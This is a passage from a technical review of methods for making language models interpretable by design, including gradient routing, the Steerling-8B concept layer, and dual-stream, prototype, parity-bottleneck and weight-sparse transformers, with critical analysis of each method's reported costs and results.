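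AlKhamissi and colleagues report that the model matched or outperformed two controls trained on the same data: an undivided model and one with the same four-way structure but no assigned roles. Assigning the roles therefore did not appear to reduce accuracy. The models were small, with up to about 3 billion weights before copying, and the copies make them take up much more memory than the undivided control. The project's website, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), reports further gains from removing the least relevant expert. But for some benchmarks the researchers chose which expert to remove by looking at the results, which makes the gains look larger than a user could expect.

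The names describe which tokens each expert handles, but they don't explain its calculations. The experts pass each other ordinary hidden states, so a person can see that a sentence went to the Logic expert but can't follow how the expert processed it.

### Controlling where a network learns

Gradient routing assigns roles without a router having to choose between experts. In ordinary training, each example can change every weight that contributed to the output. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these changes depending on the example. For a hidden value $h$ and a mask $m$, which is 1 for "learn here" and 0 for "don't", they use

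$$h'=m\,h+(1-m)\,\text{stop}(h)$$

The function "stop" leaves the value unchanged but prevents the training signal from passing back through it. So $h'$ always equals $h$, and the network calculates its output as usual. The mask only affects which weights are then updated.

For example, the researchers trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. Images of 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only the last 16. This alone doesn't separate the digits, because strokes learned from some digits are useful for drawing others, so the last 16 numbers might still respond to the strokes in a 3. A network trained on only five of the digits can compress images of the other five in a way that makes them easy to reconstruct. The researchers therefore added a penalty on the size of all 32 numbers, which discourages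 the network from using unnecessary numbers.

To check the result, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct every digit from only the last 16 numbers. It could draw 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same blurred image for every digit from 0 to 4. The decoder that received all 32 numbers reconstructed every digit well. A person can therefore know which digits each half describes, but none of the 32 numbers has a meaning of its own.

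The same method works on language models. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and directed what it learned from stories about forests and trees into extra neurons, which they then deleted. When only some of these stories were labelled, the deletion left the model less able to predict such stories than a new model trained without the labelled ones. But the model also became worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew as the researchers routed more text to the extra neurons.

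In a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA". Deleting the assigned neurons at first raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on biology text. After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two biology examples, the loss on ordinary text was only 0.03 higher than before the deletion, while the loss on biology text was still 0.18 higher. Leaving out the 20 words hardly changed the biology figure, so the neurons had also learned related material. These figures compare the same model before and after deletion, so they don't include any accuracy lost to routing during training.

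Gradient routing can also assign roles to the experts in a mixture. Cloud and colleagues wanted a program to walk to diamonds and avoid ghosts in a simple grid game, but they could see which one it had reached in only some games. They used those games to train one expert for diamonds and another for ghosts, then used only the diamond expert. With labels for 5% of squares, this expert did about as well as ordinary methods with six times as many labels. They warn that their results depend heavily on which data they route, where they send it and how strong the masks are.

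### Whether modules develop a format people could learn

Writers on AI safety forums have proposed that all of this supervision may be unnecessary. They argue that a large network must contain specialised modules, and that these modules can work together only if they exchange messages in a consistent format, just as a customer can order sculptures by number only if "statue 1" always means the same sculpture. If a network's modules do use consistent formats, researchers could learn a format once and then read every message that uses it. They could also edit a message and expect few side effects.

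After training, the weights that receive a message are fixed, so the same message in the same context always has the same effect. A module added later would probably learn an existing format more easily than it would establish a new one. Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of neurons by importance kept changing during a model's main training but stayed almost the same during later fine-tuning, with correlations above 0.99 between successive versions. This makes a stable format more plausible in a finished model, though it doesn't show that the neurons' meanings stayed the same.

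A format can be consistent without being simple. The meaning of one value might depend on hundreds of others, which the receiving module could handle easily but a person would struggle to interpret. Training also doesn't reward short messages or values with a single meaning. A numbering system that changed with the date and the weather would serve the customer and the artist just as well, as long as both knew the rule.

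The assumption about modules is also uncertain. Mittal and colleagues' networks often failed to form separate modules even when the task had clearly separate rules. Han and colleagues found more separation in language models, but they identified sets of neurons, not the messages that pass between those sets. In a transformer, these neurons add their results to a shared hidden state that all later layers can use, so there may be no private channel to decode. The forum argument itself includes the possibility that many small modules might each develop a different format, in which case learning one would reveal little about the others.

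Joint training can distort what a module's messages mean, even when people have defined the format in advance. This happened with Koh and colleagues' concept values and Subramanian and colleagues' `find` module. The answers were often correct, but anyone who relied on the labels would have misread the messages.

A better test would be to work out the format of the messages from some inputs, then edit the messages for new inputs, predicting the effects beforehand. Cloud and colleagues did something close to this when they made a language model write about California by adding to a single hidden value. But they knew which value to change because they had used gradient routing to put "California" there.

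## Language models that predict through named concepts

Developers can leave a language model undivided and name the contents of its last hidden state. Naming a model's experts, by contrast, doesn't make the hidden states that pass between them readable. A transformer computes a hidden state $h$ for each position in a text, and an output layer scores every token in the vocabulary by comparing $h$ with that token's vector. A concept layer between the transformer and the output layer expresses $h$ in terms of named concepts, much as Koh and colleagues used concepts such as beaks and wings.

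In February 2026, Guide Labs released a large model of this kind, Steerling-8B, with about 8 billion weights and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it and estimates how much the concept layer reduced performance. Steerling is a diffusion language model, so it learned by filling in hidden tokens. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, not strictly from left to right. The concept layer works the same way in an ordinary left-to-right model.

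### Rebuilding the hidden state

Two small networks read $h$ at each position. One gives each of 33,732 named concepts a value $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The other gives values $u_j$ to 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model works out for itself. Every concept also has a vector, $K_i$ or $U_j$, of the same length as $h$. The layer multiplies values by vectors and adds them up:

$$\hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j,\qquad \varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u$$

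The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts fail to reproduce. The output layer receives $\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$, so if $W_y$ is the vector for token $y$, that token's score is

$$\ell_y=\hat k\cdot W_y+\hat u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Suppose the model is scoring the word "goal" for a gap in a match report. The concept "football" has a value of 0.8, and the dot product of its vector and the vector for "goal" is 2.5, so it adds 2.0 to the score. If the other named concepts add 0.5, the unnamed ones 1.5 and the residual 0.5, the total is 4.5. Setting "football" to 0 lowers the score to exactly 2.5, which makes "goal" about seven times less likely relative to a word that the concept doesn't affect. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per token, so a person has up to 160 contributions to look through.

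Because the residual $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever the other two parts leave over, the three parts always add up to $h$, and the output layer receives the same numbers it would have received without a concept layer. Anyone can split any model's hidden state this way, even with random vectors, so whether the named part matters depends entirely on training. Steerling's training therefore drops the residual at random, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, which pushes the model to put the information it needs into the concepts.

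### The four loss terms

The training loss is a sum of four terms, which Steerling weights equally:

$$L=L_{\text{LM}}+L_{\text{concept}}+L_{\text{rec}}+L_{\text{indep}}$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions of hidden tokens, calculated from the rebuilt state.

$L_{\text{concept}}$ compares the named values with concept labels. The labels apply to passages, typically of about 150 tokens, and don't say which tokens express a concept. The model therefore combines its values for concept $c$ at the hidden tokens $t$ of a passage into one probability that the concept appears at least once:

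$$k_c^{\text{passage}}=1-\prod_{t}(1-k_{c,t})$$

Values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens give 0.78, and so does a value of 0.01 at each of 150 tokens. The loss therefore trains the model to detect whether a passage mentions football, but only loosely constrains where in the passage the value rises.

The unnamed concepts are a side channel by design, since $L_{\text{rec}}$ trains them to reproduce whatever remains of $h$ after subtracting the correctly labelled named concepts.

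$L_{\text{indep}}$ penalises covariance between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ so that the unnamed concepts don't duplicate the named ones. It detects only linear relationships, so it could miss a non-linear copy of a named concept.

### A library of 33,000 concepts

Earlier language models with concept layers used short lists of concepts. According to Madsen and colleagues, CB-LLM (Sun and colleagues, 2025) used concepts supplied by ChatGPT for datasets of film reviews, Yelp reviews and news. The news concepts were world, sport, business and technology, the same four categories that a classifier for that dataset chooses from. A list like that is too narrow to describe a language model that writes about any subject.

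Guide Labs built a much larger library, called Atlas, mostly with other AI models:

1. A language model read 44 million short passages from web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and described them with about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
2. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters. A language model rated how coherent each cluster was, and about 17,000 failed. It named the rest, and the team merged near-duplicates.
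3. A smaller network learned to assign the final labels and applied them to 11 billion passages of training text.

All but about 130 of the labels describe content. The others cover tone, references to demographic groups and, in eight cases, matters relevant to alignment.

Human checks were small but fairly encouraging. For 100 concepts, nine people looked at lists of words that are unusually common in passages with the concept's label. They saw a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and noise in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5. Atlas's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or 2.08 for names borrowed from related concepts.

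The names usually fit the word lists, but the labels on individual passages fit less closely. A language model rated the relevance of the smaller network's labels at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 meant that the concept was minimally present. Steerling's training uses these labels as the ground truth for which concepts are present.

### Substituting the labels for the predictions

To limit leakage, Steerling's training sometimes replaces the predicted $\hat k$ with the version calculated from the true concept labels, a method adapted from Koh and colleagues' independent training. The replacement rate starts at 100% and falls to 50% over the first half of the main training run. It then falls to zero during a final run on 150 billion tokens, because no labels will be available when people use the model.

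The substitution rate affected how well concepts matched their names in a smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights before the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues took the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most and had a language model score, from 1 to 5, how well they matched the concept's name. The score reached about 3.7 when the substitution rate stayed at 50%, but stalled near 2.6 when the rate fell to zero. The loss and benchmark results were the same in both cases.

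It is harder to tell how well Steerling recognises its concepts. Its concept loss of 0.002 is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent. If a passage has about eight labels, as in the data used to check the labelling network, a predictor that gave every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002, so the loss is very weak evidence that Steerling recognises concepts well. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B*, gives a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2%. AUC is the probability that a concept that is present gets a higher value than one that is absent. If the figure holds within a single passage, there are so many concepts that a present one would still rank below roughly 1,300 absent ones on average.

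### What the scaling study compared

Guide Labs first claimed in December 2025 that interpretability lowers a model's performance by a small, constant amount. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) called interpretability a "fixed tax" in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. They trained small, medium and large models with and without the concept layer, and the learning curves on five benchmarks almost overlapped.

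The 2026 study is more thorough. It covers four families of models, left-to-right and diffusion, each with and without the layer, and with base networks of 10 million to 5 billion weights. For each of four compute budgets, Madsen and colleagues trained four to six sizes of model. A small model can process more text for the same budget and a large one less, so the lowest loss usually falls somewhere in between. They then fitted how the best size $P^*$ and the lowest loss $L^*$ change with compute $C$:

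$$P^*(C)\propto C^{\alpha_P},\qquad L^*(C)\propto C^{\alpha_L}$$

A separate fit estimates the floor $L_\infty$ that the loss would approach with unlimited weights $P$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(P,D)=L_\infty+\frac{A_P}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{A_D}{D^{\beta}}$$

The table gives the results with 90% intervals.

| Family | Size exponent $\alpha_P$ | Loss exponent $\alpha_L$ | Floor $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
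| Left-to-right | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.503 (0.442 to 0.598) | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The size exponent in the last row comes from an earlier version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. An appendix to the later version gives 0.503 in a table but 0.686 in the text, so it is unclear whether the concept layer raised or lowered this exponent for diffusion models.

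### Whether the cost is small and fixed

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer shifts the exponents by a "small, fixed" amount for each type of model and that its performance penalty doesn't grow with scale. The fits don't really support a fixed penalty, because if two families have different loss exponents, the ratio between their losses keeps changing as compute grows.

The fits show models with the concept layer improving faster with size than models without it, but they probably exaggerate the difference. Taken literally, they imply that the concept models would eventually overtake the others, with a floor about 0.7 nats lower. I doubt that anyone at Guide Labs believes this, and their own explanation is more plausible. The library has the same number of concepts whatever the size of the model, so the layer holds 89% of the weights in the smallest model and about 4% in Steerling.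 The smallest models can't use such a large layer well, which raises their losses and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. The study can't separate this distortion from the layer's lasting effect on loss.

The matched comparison also covers a narrow range of compute. The budgets run from $6\times10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations without the layer and from $10^{19}$ to about $3\times10^{20}$ with it, so they overlap over only a factor of ten, although the paper refers to three orders of magnitude. Steerling used $7.6\times10^{22}$ operations, about 250 times the largest budget with the layer and 760 times the largest without it.

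The fit to the small concept models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is a respectable result for so large an extrapolation, and much better than the 2.25 that a straight line on a logarithmic plot predicted. Steerling's loss is therefore roughly what smaller models with the layer would suggest, but this comparison doesn't show how much the layer hurts performance. Measuring that would require training the same 8-billion-weight model without the layer, which Madsen and colleagues don't report doing. It would have taken a lot of compute, since Steerling's main training run took 161,000 GPU-hours.

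The small models can't replace the missing comparison with an otherwise identical model without concepts. They give an estimated loss floor of 2.66 for diffusion models without concepts. On that best estimate, even a model that reached the floor would beat Steerling by only 0.06, but at the lower end of the interval the gap would be 0.77.

The most informative result on lost performance probably comes from an experiment in the paper's appendix. Madsen and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-weight network without the residual, so that every prediction had to go through named or unnamed concepts. The loss was higher from the start and stayed higher. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the stricter model lost nearly half of the original's improvement over guessing. The team kept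 the residual for this reason.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim, because Ismail and colleagues described a layer with no residual and reported hardly any loss in performance. The designs may have differed in other ways. For example, the later one compresses the vectors of the unnamed concepts to about a fifteenth of their size, which leaves them less able to replace the residual. The 2026 study found only a small performance loss in a design whose output layer receives $h$ unchanged, so it is not very surprising that the model performs almost like an ordinary one.

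### The comparison with other companies' models

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute, rather than with an otherwise identical model without named concepts. They say Steerling's performance comes within about 10% of those models' average.

| Model | Average of 7 benchmarks, base model | Average of 6 benchmarks, after instruction tuning |
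|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Mean of the peers | 57.8 | 45.4 |

The claim holds for the base model, which averages 11% below the mean of its peers. But the shortfall is 26% after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests.

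Neither number isolates the effect of the concept layer. Steerling had less compute, which should lower its scores whatever its design. Its training also had two problems that had little to do with concepts. The training schedule hid too many tokens at once in the later stages, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from their peak. The training text also contained little mathematics or code. The final run on 150 billion tokens addressed both problems and raised the average over a similar set of benchmarks by about 10 points, more than the 6 points that separate the base model from its peers. Since other factors can have effects this large, the concept layer might account for most of the gap or none of it.

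Guide Labs also designed the layer, chose the metrics and ran all of these comparisons. It has been fairly open about what went wrong, including the failed schedule and the performance lost by removing the residual, but no outside team has yet repeated the matched runs.

### How much the named concepts contribute

Madsen and colleagues report a concept contribution of 0.876 for the base model, which they define as

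$$\frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|+|\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

averaged over predictions. In the "goal" example, the named concepts add 2.5, the unnamed ones 1.5 and the residual 0.5, which gives 4.0 out of 4.5, or 0.89. It would also be 0.89 if the named concepts added 0.1 and the unnamed ones 3.9. The paper gives no separate figure for the named concepts, so their share could be anything up to 0.876. There are three times as many unnamed concepts, up to four times as many are active at once, and their training target is everything the labels leave out. It would be unsurprising if they did most of the work.

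The formula also ignores signs. If the named concepts add 5, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the contribution is 0.91, even though the concepts cancel out and the final score of 1 comes from the residual.

A more direct check is to delete parts of the trained model. According to the release post, deleting the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is decent evidence that the named and unnamed concepts together supply most of the information the output layer uses. That can be true even though training without a residual harms the model. The obvious next experiment is to calculate Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score, treating the residual and the unnamed concepts together as the side channel.

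Madsen and colleagues also claim that models become more interpretable as they grow. All four of their measures improved with compute in the small models, but the extrapolations to Steerling were mixed. Steerling scored 1.55 on overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better. A fit based on compute alone had predicted 2.16, and the paper presents the result as better than expected. But a second fit, which accounts for model size and training text separately and matches the small models more closely, had predicted 0.62, so Steerling did much worse than expected by that standard. The overlap rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning, while the other measures held steady or improved slightly.

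### Readable values without readable reasoning

The forum critics worry that Steerling's labelled concepts might play no part in its decisions, because a loss on concept labels only rewards values that match the labels, whether or not the model uses them. An ordinary probe has the same weakness, since it can show that a hidden state contains information but not that the model uses it.

Guide Labs replies that its model uses its concepts to compute the output. Unlike a probe's output, which the model doesn't use, the "football" value multiplies a vector that goes into the score for "goal". Anyone can therefore calculate how changing the value will affect the score, then make the change and see exactly that effect.

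The reply is correct but limited, because adding a vector to the last hidden state of any language model changes its scores by a predictable amount, whether or not the vector has a name. The linear path guarantees that an edit to "football" will affect the output, but not that the value means football or that the model relied on it before the edit. Madsen and colleagues accept the point about meaning, giving the example of a "sports" value that also encodes gender. The calculated effect of changing that value would be correct, but its name would still be misleading.

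Their experiments show that steering, which means pushing the model towards a concept while it writes, gives limited control over the text. A language model scored the text for 72 concepts on two scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, before the final run | 1.07 | 0.97 |
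| Steering, after the final run | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering brought out the concepts more strongly than a prompt did, but the text was worse. Before the final run, about a third of the less common concepts didn't activate at any strength. The final run specifically trained the model to respond to an injected concept with words typical of it. Better steering after this training is useful for controlling the model, but it is weak evidence that the model uses the same concepts without steering. Steering also adds the concept's vector inside the transformer, several steps before the concept layer, so it doesn't test the linear path on its own.

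Suppressing a concept gave slight evidence that the vectors encode more than their names describe. Subtracting the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" lowered the scores of publishing words, as intended, but raised the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Guide Labs now applies the subtraction only to words whose scores the concept raises.

Even with perfect names, the concept layer would explain only the last step. Steerling's 32 transformer layers run before any concept gets a value, and they are as opaque as those of any other model. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. If someone asks for 17 × 24 and the model answers 408, the concept layer might show large contributions from "multiplication" and "arithmetic". Those concepts would help explain why the answer is a number, but they would probably contribute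 about as much to 418. The computation that led to 408 specifically happened in the layers below, and its result would most likely reach the output through the unnamed concepts or the residual.

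## Transformers rebuilt with separate internal channels

Some researchers have changed the transformer's own layers to keep different parts of the computation separate. Guide Labs instead added a concept layer on top of a transformer in Steerling-8B.

An ordinary transformer keeps one vector for each token of the text, and each layer changes it in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, using several units called heads that work in parallel. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector on its own. Each step calculates something from the vector $x$ and adds the result to it:

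$$x'=x^{(\ell)}+\text{Attn}(x^{(\ell)}),\qquad x^{(\ell+1)}=x'+\text{FFN}(x')$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, which is unrelated to Steerling's residual $\varepsilon$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. All the layers exchange information through it, but it does no processing itself.

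### Why a shared vector is hard to read

Suppose an attention head adds 3 to one entry of the stream, and a feed-forward layer later subtracts 1. The next layer receives an entry that has risen by 2, the same as if each had added 1. A researcher can record every addition separately, but this only partly helps, because each component calculated its addition from the combined total of all earlier ones.

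The entries also have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that someone could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no particular reason for the 17th entry, for example, to represent anything a person could name.

The stream is also crowded. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, so after 25 layers, about 100 neurons per entry have written to it. Layers therefore probably store many pieces of information in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads delete what earlier layers wrote, perhaps to free up space.

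### Two designs from 2023

In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) gave every word 16 fixed "sense vectors". The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far, with no negative weights. A sense vector makes the same words more likely in every context, so a person can list them. One sense of "science" promotes "fiction" and "denial", and another promotes "settled". But an ordinary transformer calculates the weights, so a person can't see why the model uses a particular sense.

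A Backpack with 170 million weights had a perplexity of 20.1, almost the same as the 20.2 of a transformer with 124 million. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better. The Backpack did worse on BLiMP, a test of English grammar, scoring 76.3% compared with the transformer's 81.9%.

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) restricts what each attention head or feed-forward block can add to the residual stream. The model replaces each output with a combination of a few vectors from a learned list before adding it to the stream. The vectors get their roles during training, so people afterwards have to work out what each one means.

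### Separate streams for attention and feed-forward layers

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, divide the stream into two parts that add up to the usual total:

$$x=x_t+x_e$$

The token stream $x_t$ starts as the token's vector, and only attention adds to it. The context stream $x_e$ starts at zero, and only feed-forward layers add to it. Attention uses the sum of the two streams to weight the tokens but copies information only from the token stream. A feed-forward result can therefore affect how much weight each token gets, but attention never copies that result to another token. The names are a little misleading, since information from the surrounding words goes into the token stream.

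Kerce and Fox also limit how much the heads can mix. Their model has six heads and a stream of 516 numbers, so each head gets a slice of 86. Dense mixing, as in an ordinary transformer, lets every number affect every other, while independent mixing restricts each head to its own slice. They recommend Kronecker mixing, which gives each head a weighted sum of the six slices, with one weight for each pair of heads.

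| Mixing | Weights in one attention mixing matrix | Validation loss | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 266,256 | 2.42 | |
| Kronecker in attention | 36 | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent in attention | 44,376 | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent everywhere | 44,376 | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The abstract lists 29 million weights for the model, but the description of the experiments lists about 23 million. A 0.20 increase in loss means the probability the model assigns to the correct next token falls by about 18% on average.

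These figures don't include the effect of having two streams, because all four models have them, including the dense one, which Kerce and Fox call a standard transformer. In a separate test with a different vocabulary and less training, dividing the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3.5%. If the two effects simply combine, the recommended design would have a loss about 6% higher than an ordinary transformer's, and the fully independent one about 12% higher.

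In return, a person can see whether attention or a feed-forward layer made a given change. The 36 Kronecker weights also form a table showing how strongly each head draws on the others. In the trained model, head 0 took input from many heads and sent output to many others.

Isolating the heads also made at least one of them more specialised. When a pronoun or description referred back to an earlier word, one head in the independent-attention model attended mainly to that word in 48.3% of the samples, compared with 25–30% for the heads of the dense model.

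Nobody has assigned a meaning to either stream or to any of the 86 numbers in a slice. Removing the token stream raised the loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. These results show only that the model needs both streams and depends more on the token stream, though Kerce and Fox take them as confirmation that the streams have separate functions. Kerce and Fox acknowledge that working out what the feed-forward layers compute requires other methods. They trained on school materials, and expect readable structure to be easier to learn from such text than from web text.

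In another test, Kerce and Fox sharpened attention so much that each head attended to little more than one token. The loss rose by 16% with Kronecker mixing, 20% with dense mixing and 27% with independent attention. They suggest that the models had learned discrete algorithms. If so, the dense model had learned them too, so separating the heads wasn't necessary for learning them.

### Channels that carry themes between words

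The Prototype Transformer, which Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prototype Transformer*, replaces attention with 32 channels in each layer. Each channel has a prototype, a trained vector that determines which tokens use it. A write gate divides each earlier token $j$ among the channels, giving channel $k$ a share $w_{j,k}$ that depends on how similar the token's vector is to the prototype. The channel then holds a running average:

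$$m_{i,k}=\frac{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{j,k}\,v_j}{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{j,k}}$$

Here $v_j$ is the information from token $j$, and $\beta_k$ makes older tokens count less. If $\beta_k$ is 0.9, a token's influence halves about every 6.6 tokens. A read gate controls how much of each channel reaches the current token $i$.

If "nurse" and "Tuesday" go into the same channel, the average blurs them together. The model therefore tends to predict better when unrelated words use different channels, which could give the channels distinct themes without concept labels.

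The largest version has 12 layers and a stream of 512 numbers. Its perplexity was 29.5, worse than the 25.8 of a transformer of the same depth and width, modelled on Meta's LLaMA and trained on the same text. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it averaged 67.6, while the transformer averaged 71.6. However, a language model acting as judge preferred its text to the transformer's.

Smaller versions of the prototype model did particularly poorly on long passages. Increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens lowered the transformer's perplexity from 62.7 to 61.9 but raised the prototype's from 80.7 to 83.0. Yordanov and colleagues think this is because all information from earlier text has to fit through the channels. The advantage of the channels is that computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with the square of the length as in ordinary attention.

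The researchers tested whether the channels match nameable concepts by giving GPT-5.1 the ten passages that most strongly activated each prototype. GPT-5.1 rated from 1 to 10 how clearly one theme stood out, and counted the unrelated themes.

| Unit | Clarity of main theme | Unrelated themes |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| Best sparse autoencoder features from the transformer | 5.9 | 4.3 |
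| Transformer attention heads | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Null baseline | 3.2 | 7.0 |

Prototypes did best, but a typical one still covered about four themes, so a single name would leave much of its content out.

Interventions give better evidence for a few prototypes. Disrupting one that seemed to represent women lowered the probability of the word "women" by 3.1% on average and by up to 16.6%. Disrupting one associated with men raised the probability of "women" by up to 17%. For "COVID", disrupting the relevant prototypes lowered the probability by 4.5% on average and by up to 22%. Perplexity on the test sentences usually changed by less than 1%. These prototypes affect the words their labels suggest, but Yordanov and colleagues chose them because they looked meaningful, and they warn that the labels are approximations.

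### A sparse code before every feed-forward layer

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) return to the idea behind codebook features in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Their Parity Transformer converts the stream into a small set of active features before each feed-forward layer, which receives only the vector rebuilt from those features. Tamkin and colleagues had tested their learned lists on models of up to 410 million weights. Storing a long list for every layer takes a lot of memory, so Mack and colleagues instead calculate each feature's direction from its number.

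For a stream of $d$ entries, each entry of the direction is $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, depending on whether a chosen group of the number's binary digits contains an even or odd number of 1s. Take feature 5, which is 101 in binary, and a stream of four entries:

| Entry | Digits checked | Number of 1s | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 1, odd | −½ |
| 2 | second | 0, even | +½ |
| 3 | first and third | 2, even | +½ |
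| 4 | first and second | 1, odd | −½ |

With suitable groups of digits, the directions are nearly perpendicular, so the features interfere little with each other. For a stream of 1,024 numbers, this method can produce about a million directions. To avoid scoring every feature, the model scores a first group, keeps the strongest, and then scores only the features linked to those.

The directions have no inherent meaning. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will acquire interpretable uses if the model can activate only a few at a time.

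The Parity Transformers had about 200 million and 1.3 billion weights, and each trained on 20 billion tokens. Ordinary transformers of the same sizes reached about the same loss with 2.13 billion and 3 billion tokens, so the Parity Transformers needed 9.4 and 6.7 times as many. The two-level versions also took 1.47 and 1.22 times as long per token. Multiplying these figures gives about 14 times the training time for the smaller model and 8 times for the larger one, but the paper gives the whole range of 8 to 14 for the larger model.

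The larger Parity Transformer scored 38.5% on HellaSwag, compared with 37.0% for the ordinary model. Mack and colleagues say the bottleneck imposes no obvious ceiling on ability. That may be true at this level, but their ordinary models were trained on far less text, so the comparison doesn't show how far behind a Parity Transformer would be with equal data.

The evidence on concepts is mixed. Mack and colleagues compared the built-in features with those that sparse autoencoders found in the ordinary transformers. On three tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun for a name, researchers could change the model's answer by editing fewer built-in features than autoencoder features. The built-in features were also slightly better at detecting given concepts. But they scored 0.80 on automatic interpretability, which uses a language model to describe what features respond to, while the two kinds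 of autoencoder scored 0.86 and 0.89. This is the most direct test of whether people could name the features, but it is a weak one because, as Mack and colleagues note, autoencoders trained on the activity of untrained transformers with random weights score almost as well as those trained on real ones.

Mack and colleagues say that no hidden channel can influence the feed-forward computation. This holds for the input to each feed-forward layer, but attention still reads the full stream. They tried putting the bottleneck before attention as well, but the features became harder to interpret. Positive and negative values of the same feature also usually had unrelated meanings, so they had to treat each feature as two.

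### Fewer connections instead of named channels

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes models that keep a single stream and assign no meanings to its parts. The researchers forced most of the models' weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from or write to only a few entries of the stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

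The models learned from Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss.

One circuit closes a string with the matching quotation mark, using just nine connections. An early layer produces one signal for any opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

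Another circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is stronger evidence that the researchers understand the circuit than giving a neuron a plausible label.

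These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other jobs. Explaining a single circuit took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have an understandable role on their own, far more than in ordinary models.

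### Costs in different units

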